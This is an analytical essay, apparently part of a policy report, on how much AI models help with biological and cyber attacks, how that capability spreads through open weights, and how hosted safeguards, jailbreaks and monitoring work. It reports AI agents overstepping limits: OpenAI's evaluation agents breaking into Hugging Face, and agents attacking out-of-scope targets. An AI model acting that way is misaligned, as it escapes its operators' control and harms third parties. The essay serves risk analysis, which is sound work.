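Testers can also give the model a realistic task and software tools, and let it work alone as an agent. This suits computer attacks, where the model may be able to do the whole job. A failure can mean only that the testers gave the model too small a budget or poor tools, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A success carries over only to targets about as well defended as the simulated one.

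### Biology on paper

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025. According to OpenAI, the test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, some with pictures. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

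AI models quickly passed the expert average. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, and Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its leading model without the usual safeguards. Both scores are about two and a half times the expert average.

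Outscoring virologists on the test doesn't make the models better virologists, because a working virologist can look at the dish, repeat the experiment or ask a colleague. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge rather than the ability to complete a misuse project.

AI helps novices with biology tasks that are done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices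 were not using the models' full capabilities.

### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Earlier trials had involved ten people or fewer, or lasted only a short time. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks, without a teacher or a written procedure. Together the tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless.

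The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift, but it is weak evidence against it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

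More detailed measures suggest a small benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant, at 80% versus 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

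Forecasters overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite a forecast from it of 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

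The participants' behaviour explains some of the shortfall. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the physical technique. On one task the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, errors that a beginner is unlikely to catch. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models most did no better than the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, compares the trial with the computer-based one and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

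It is hard to tell whether the trial overstates or understates how much AI helps an attacker. It left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models are more than a year old, and people with more practice might have got better help from them. The volunteers were also beginners. Someone halfway through a biology doctorate can tell a good answer from a bad one and already knows how to handle the equipment. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of such people.

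### What the developers conclude about their own models

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High, and it says further laboratory trials might change that. On three of the four tests, Astra passed the level OpenAI had set from expert scores. On the fourth, on correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41% against an expert mark of 54%.

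One of the three passes depends on how refusals are scored. On 60 questions about practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as correct to avoid mistaking caution for ignorance, which raises the score to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores.

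Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model could help someone develop weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic science degree make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, though it said this is hard to establish, and judged that the model fell short of the higher one. Anthropic had said of an earlier model, Mythos 5, that the judgment that it fell short of the higher threshold was "much less clear" than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

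As part of the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and estimates that turned out to be guesses, and the model reassured users about obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew the subject caught these errors more often, so the errors mainly hinder amateurs.

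A second exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. The sample was very small, and the teams produced only research plans, not working products. Still, the exercise suggests that AI already makes up for much of a trained scientist's inexperience in a neighbouring field, at least at the planning stage.

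### Computer attacks

Testing is easier here, because a model can carry out the attack itself and the testers can see whether it worked. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the tasks that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classes as expert-level. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Such tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network and tested whether models could carry out a 32-step attack on it, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By May 2026, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks that models could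 complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

These networks are easy targets. The attacker starts with access, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, as AISI acknowledges. So the results show what a model could do to a small organisation with poor security, of which there are many. Open-weight models can also do this. When the US standards agency NIST ran Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on the 32-step simulation, the model finished once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

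Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one test, OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. It compromised the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has notified the makers of both products.

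Outside testers found a similar improvement but saw a limit. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that the security company Irregular set in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These limits seem at odds with the Critical rating, but OpenAI's own test allowed up to 64 copies of the model to work together for many hours, which may explain some of the difference. Astra's 100% score on a public test built from known browser flaws deserves less weight, because OpenAI thinks it may be inflated, as the model had probably seen some of those flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was supposed to use and succeeded by recalling another.

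Trials with people are rarer in this field. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which companies invite people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Forty testers, matched in pairs by experience, each spent eight hours on an identical copy of a network, and one of each pair had an AI agent. The AI users found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines. But a tester working without AI got the best individual score, and the same agent running alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine. Experienced people evidently added something to the AI's work that the novices in Zhang's biology study had not. The AI users also attacked targets outside the agreed limits much more often.

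Criminals and state-sponsored groups have also used AI in real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty companies and government agencies. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and the group got into a small number of its targets. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained secrets that were actually public. Anthropic was able to detect both cases because the attackers used a hosted model. Developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines, so public reports probably understate how much attackers use AI.

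In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. No malicious human was behind the break-in, so it was a failure of control rather than misuse, but it shows that AI agents can get into a real technology company as well as a simulated one.

### The tacit-knowledge objection

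Many specialists in biological weapons think attackers have been held back less by a lack of information than by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down, and by the difficulty of keeping a secret technical project going for years. On this view, an AI adviser that supplies more information does not address the main obstacles.

Suppose an attacker must succeed at five independent stages, with a 50% chance at each of the first four and a 5% chance at the fifth, which depends on manual skill. The overall chance of success is 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3%. If AI raises the chance at each of the first four stages to 95% and leaves the fifth unchanged, the overall chance rises to about 4%, roughly 13 times as high. Further help with those four stages could never raise it above 5%. The objection is therefore right that the hardest stage sets a ceiling, but help with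 the other stages can still greatly increase the attacker's chance of success.

The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose attacks were terrible but killed far fewer people than it intended. It had thousands of recruits, including trained scientists, and a man who had studied virology as a graduate student led its biological programme. The cult released bacteria and toxins several times in the early 1990s, and as far as anyone knows nobody died. Its chemists had more success, and their sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. Members hurriedly made a second batch for the Tokyo subway attack the next year because they expected a police raid.

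Aum's failure to make effective biological weapons supports the sceptics, but less strongly than it seems to. Some of the cult's mistakes were technical ones that a competent adviser might have caught, and current models are good at working out why an experiment failed. Haste, secrecy and obedience to an erratic leader also contributed, and advice would not have fixed those. AI might still reduce these problems indirectly, because a project that needs fewer people has fewer who could quarrel, leak information or go to the police. Aum is also a single case, so although it shows that money and scientists do not guarantee success, we cannot infer from it how often similar groups would fail.

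The Cambridge trial partly supports the sceptic. As the objection predicts, AI users finished the central tasks no more often than novices without AI, and they valued videos over chatbots. But more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five of those novices finished all three central tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. If tacit knowledge were as strong a barrier as some claim, almost none should have managed this. The trial suggests that manual skill is less of a barrier in some tasks than experts had assumed, and that the AI of 2025 did little to lower it further.

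### Whether terrorists would use it

Uplift measured in a trial becomes a danger only if violent people choose to use AI. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated technology, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the expected effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. A 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense concludes that AI companies should take help with conventional attacks about as seriously as help with chemical or biological ones.

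That may be good advice for preventing the next bombing. But attackers prefer simple weapons partly because the others are difficult, which AI could change. The instability argument also concerns only the few people who would want to kill millions.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues start from the assumption that a major attack is possible. A pre-mortem is a planning exercise in which people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and ask what caused it. Casper and his colleagues examine how particular mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack that depends on AI. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may occur. Publishing predictions is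 useful because almost any account of a disaster's causes can look obvious afterward. But these predictions are about how the first attack will happen, not whether it will, so years without an attack would not count against them.

Some estimates of the risk come from surveys of expert opinion rather than from measurement. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons between rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the figure is not an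 estimate of how likely mass death is.

### How far the evidence supports the instability argument

For biology, the trial results can go into the hazard formula from the previous section. The example there assumed that an attacker without AI never succeeds, so a leak that extended access from a tenth of attackers to all of them raised the hazard tenfold. Suppose instead that attackers sometimes succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies their chance by *r*. If a share *c* of attackers has the AI, the hazard is proportional to 1 + *c*(*r* − 1), and the same leak multiplies it by

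*r* / (1 + 0.1(*r* − 1)).

Starting again from an invented hazard of 0.5% a year, the leak would have these effects:

| Uplift ratio *r* | Hazard per year after the leak | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uplift) | 0.5% | 61% |
| 1.42 (Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate) | 0.68% | 51% |
| 2.62 (top of their interval) | 1.1% | 32% |
| Attack impossible without AI | 5% | under 1% |

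If uplift is as small as the laboratory trial suggests, a leak would be harmful but not decisive. The ratio could be larger for a whole attack than for one task, because gains at successive stages may multiply, and three stages at 1.42 each would give 2.9. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three central tasks together was 1.32. However, the trial tested beginners using 2025 models. It did not test trained scientists, alone or in a small team, using a 2026 model without safeguards, and Anthropic's assessments give most cause for concern about that case. The evidence supports the premise that AI makes biological knowledge easy to apply at the planning stage. It does not yet show that AI makes a deadly result easy to produce, so it does not support the claim that one leak of a current model would end biological safety for good.

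The same premise is much better supported for computer attacks. The model can carry out the attack itself, so the user needs little skill and can multiply the number of attacks by running more copies. Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier, because an agent can see at once whether an attempt worked and try again, while a biologist may wait days for a result. An open-weight model has already completed a simulated attack from start to finish. If safety meant freedom from frequent and serious break-ins, the results of 2026 would be strong evidence for the argument.

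Safety here means avoiding attacks that kill millions, and nothing in the cyber evidence comes near that. The criminals and spies caught so far took data and money. Victims can often restore their systems, and a software maker that learns of a flaw can fix it for every customer, whereas a contagious disease keeps spreading after it is identified. A long attack on electricity, water or hospitals could kill on a large scale, but the tests of break-in skill do not measure how likely that is. Computer attacks provide the clearest evidence that expert skill can be copied cheaply, but the case for irreversible catastrophe still rests mostly on biology, where the measured help from AI is smaller and much less certain.

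## How a dangerous capability spreads from a few developers to many people

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated computer attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later, outsiders could get strong abilities of the same kind from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite a NIST assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber capabilities.

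A dangerous capability can spread beyond its first developer in several ways. Other developers can train their own models, possibly on the first model's answers, and may then publish the weights. Someone can steal the first model's weights, or an employee can take the know-how to a rival. Some of these routes take years and cost millions, while others take months and cost the user almost nothing.

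### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets concern whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, while fixed-capability targets concern a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced systems cost more to train every year, so few organisations can build them and a government can hope to keep track of them all. But once somebody has reached a given level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because an attack that is possible with a 2026 model will still be possible with that model in 2030 unless defences have improved.

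Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owns a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, so the world's success in keeping bombs from terrorists is a poor guide to AI.

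Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the fall in cost with a simple model. Money buys computation, and computation buys performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the amount a developer spends on computation for training, *f*ₕ converts dollars into a number of operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into the finished model's performance *p*. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ, and better training methods improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement has an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, because a given sum buys better performance and the biggest spenders move further ahead.

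In the paper's main example, a large company gains a new ability first, then a smaller company does, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large company has something much better. The leaders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even as everything they once had to themselves becomes common.

Their lead helps defenders if the better model can find and repair weaknesses before people with a weaker model exploit them. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases. It may not work in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead also shrinks when a task has a ceiling, because a model that is already almost perfect at it has little room to improve and the others catch up.

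### Training a model from scratch

Suppose the cost of training a model to a fixed level starts at *C* and halves every *h* years. After *t* years it is *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*), so a person with a budget of *B* can afford it after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) years.

If the first model costs $100 million and a person has $10,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes about 13.3 halvings. If the cost halves every six months, that takes 6.6 years.

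The historical figures that Pilz and colleagues collected suggest a slightly slower pace. Training an image classifier to a standard accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving about every 0.52 years. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price, a halving every 0.60 years. The research group Epoch AI later found that the price of using a model with a given performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, halving at least every 0.58 years. The table is based on the assumption that training costs fall at the same rate.

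| Budget | Halvings needed from $100 million | Wait if *h* = 0.5 | Wait if *h* = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| $1 million | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |
| $100,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 5.8 years |
| $10,000 | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 7.7 years |

Errors in the starting cost have little effect on the timeline. A model that cost $1 billion instead of $100 million would need 3.3 more halvings, which adds less than two years.

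A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each improvement as available to everyone at once. The leading developers hire many of the best researchers and keep their methods secret. The budget also covers only computation, but a real project must pay for data, failed experiments and skilled people too. The waits in the table are probably too short for somebody working alone. But few attackers would need to train a model from scratch.

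### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people pay only to run it. How soon they get a dangerous capability therefore depends on how soon some developer matches the leading developers and decides to publish, rather than on how fast training costs fall.

Running costs are usually small. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and one attempt at the UK institute's 32-step simulated network attack can use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1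 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so 100 million tokens would cost at most $1,000. In a controlled test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

Most of these are prices for hosted use, which the developer could monitor. An attacker who wanted privacy would have to run the model independently, and the best open models no longer fit on ordinary equipment. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would need more than ninety times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. A user would have to buy or rent a group of professional machines, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford but most individuals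 could not.

Smaller models reach home computers somewhat later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's hosted model o1 scored 52 on a widely used index of ability in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 small enough for such a card scored 53. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. That is still far shorter than the seven or eight years an individual would have to wait before being able to train an equivalent model.

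Models can also become more capable after their weights are published. On the technology site noze, *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the expensive first stage. K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Outsiders with enough money and skill could do the same to any weights they hold. Toner also worries that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Testing a model before release therefore cannot establish the most that people will ever be able to do with it.

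### How far open-weight models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how many days open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available hosted model had reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

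The figure depends partly on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day each day until another developer publishes something better. The lags at release show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin extrapolated from an earlier narrowing and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found a gap of three months.

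An average lag doesn't depend on the choice of a single day. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months for the period since January.

Lags in hacking ability have generally been longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry used an Epoch AI cybersecurity index and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, based on 70 short tasks and its simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extends the comparison to three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's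 weights, though neither model completed the hardest network. At the rate of progress AISI had estimated earlier, a five-month lag means that open-weight models can carry out attacks about half as long as the best models can.

Some open-weight models are further behind in cyber ability than in general ability, while others are closer. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability, but Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a July cyber evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its cyber ability resembled that of a hosted model from February, while its overall ability resembled that of one from the previous December. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so these figures do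 not show how far behind open-weight models are in biology.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to what a user would notice.

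All these comparisons measure the lag from the best hosted model on the market. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag from when an ability first existed may be longer than the published figures. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the ability in advance.

The security writer Tom Uren (2026) argued in June 2026 that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. The claim was premature, because the best open-weight model at the time performed more like the hosted models of the previous winter. By September, GLM-5.3 had made the claim largely true.

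### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student can then imitate solutions the teacher has already found instead of having to discover them by trial and error.

In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used distillation, training a small Qwen model on the outputs of its large model R1. The Qwen model was small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. In figures collected by Epoch AI, its ordinary version answered 47% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, and the distilled version answered 62%. Distillation therefore also helps explain how frontier ability reaches home computers so soon.

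Distillation is more contentious when developers train on the outputs of a rival's hosted model. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that in autumn 2026 three American security agencies acted against distillation, Anthropic renewed its complaints and strengthened its defences, and OpenAI published its first report on the subject. Chinese developers then released little of note for two months, and some observers concluded that they had depended on copying. Moonshot had said that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own changes to the model's design. 佘 presents K3.1 Pro, which appeared in late October and nearly closed the gap, as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation.

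One release cannot show whether distillation was essential. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences improved, and it has an obvious reason to deny copying, while its American rivals have one to allege it. But if distillation had been essential, the gap should start to grow as the defences improve. AISI found that in cybersecurity the gap had "broadly held" up to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, which is some evidence that blocking distillation alone will not add much time.

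If a hosted model refuses dangerous requests, a student model trained on its outputs cannot learn from the answers it withholds. But dangerous abilities sometimes develop alongside ordinary ones. According to noze, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent" cyber capabilities. A student model that learns to program very well from harmless examples may therefore also become good at hacking.

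### Theft and know-how

Pilz and colleagues say that competitors, states and major terrorist groups might steal model weights. Theft spreads a capability faster than any other route because the thief gets the leading model itself and does not have to wait for a rival to match it.

How much the theft of a model's weights matters depends on how soon other developers would release an equally capable model. If open-weight developers will match the stolen model in five months and publish the result, the theft brings general access forward by at most five months. Those months can be valuable to people repairing weaknesses, but safety that depended on keeping the ability exclusive would have ended within the year anyway. A theft could make a lasting difference if no other developer was close, or if all the others had agreed not to publish. The thief may also keep the weights secret. A government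 that stole them to gain an advantage over its rivals would have little reason to share them with terrorists, although somebody could leak the additional copy.

Knowledge of how to build advanced models also spreads, though less visibly. Pilz and colleagues observe that in 2019 OpenAI described the design, data and methods behind GPT-2, whereas in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Since leading developers stopped publishing such details, their methods have spread mainly when employees change companies, information leaks, or other researchers make the same discovery. Anyone with this knowledge still needs money and computers to build a model. Its spread therefore affects misuse mainly indirectly, by increasing the number of companies that can build dangerously capable models and could publish the weights.

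### What could make the gap wider

Newer models depend more on the computation they use while running, which favours whoever has the most. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a test in which GPT-5.3 Codex retried the hacking tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Two groups with identical model weights could therefore have very different abilities. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so American companies can run their models at a scale few others can match.

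This limits a single attacker much less than it limits a rival company. At Moonshot's prices, 10 million tokens cost at most $100. Somebody planning one attack probably would not notice the expense, though somebody who wanted to attack thousands of targets at once would.

Secrecy could also widen the gap, although the leading developers had already become secretive by 2023 and open-weight models have stayed within months of them. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that companies with hosted models could keep training them on live feedback from users. This newer advantage may be harder to copy, because a developer whose customers run the model on their own machines sees much less of that feedback. Interconnects regards the long-term outcome as mainly a question of economics, since a developer needs revenue to pay for each new generation of models.

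The largest change would come if developers stopped publishing model weights. Some have become more careful. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing it. That model still equalled Anthropic's June model on three of the British institute's simulated networks, so either the reduction was modest or it left other useful skills intact.

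If every developer near the frontier kept its weights private, and nobody stole them, outsiders would have to train equivalent models themselves. By the formula, a company with $10 million to spend would wait about two years and a person with $10,000 nearly eight. But a single developer that kept publishing its weights would bring the wait back down to months. Even if every Chinese company had stopped publishing before December 2026, Amazon's Ergo would still have been available, and the lag by Raschka's measure would have been about six months instead of three.

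## Restricting who can use a hosted model and for what

A developer's restrictions on who can use its hosted model, and for what, are most useful in the months before someone publishes an equally capable model. They also hinder people every day, most of whom mean no harm.

### The path of one request

A request for a hosted model to find security flaws in software might come from a company checking its own product or from a criminal planning to break into that company. The provider has several chances to tell them apart, starting before the request arrives.

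A provider may learn little more than an email address and payment details from someone who opens an ordinary account. For access to a less restricted model, it can require proof of identity and a professional reason. Identity checks discourage casual wrongdoers and give investigators a name to start from. They don't stop a trusted professional who turns to violence, as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins apparently did, or someone who steals an approved user's password.

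An input filter, usually a classifier, then checks the request. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes classifiers as small automated systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers sort computer security requests into those to allow, monitor or block. An input filter catches requests that are plainly about attacking someone. But it checks only the text, which can be the same whether a request to find flaws comes from an attacker or a defender.

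If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its developer has trained it to. A model takes in the whole conversation, so it can respond when a series of questions is leading toward something dangerous. But the knowledge remains in the model, and a user can try to reach it with a jailbreak, a method of getting around the model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks work only for particular requests, but a universal jailbreak works for a broad range of them.

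If the model answers, an output filter checks the text as the model produces it and can stop the answer partway. This helps when an innocent-sounding question leads to a dangerous answer, but not when the answer is dangerous only in combination with something the user already has.

Account monitoring comes later, often after the user has read the answer. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that faster filters missed. Monitoring can connect requests that looked innocent one at a time, and it works best against slow projects. Anthropic expects attackers who depend on a model's guidance to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice them. A computer attack may be over in a day, in which case monitoring can only record what happened.

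Last, the provider can close the account or report the user to the authorities. A ban is easy to evade, since the user can open another account or go to a competitor. A report can lead to an arrest, but it often comes late. By the time Anthropic exposed the extortionist in August 2025, the thefts had already happened.

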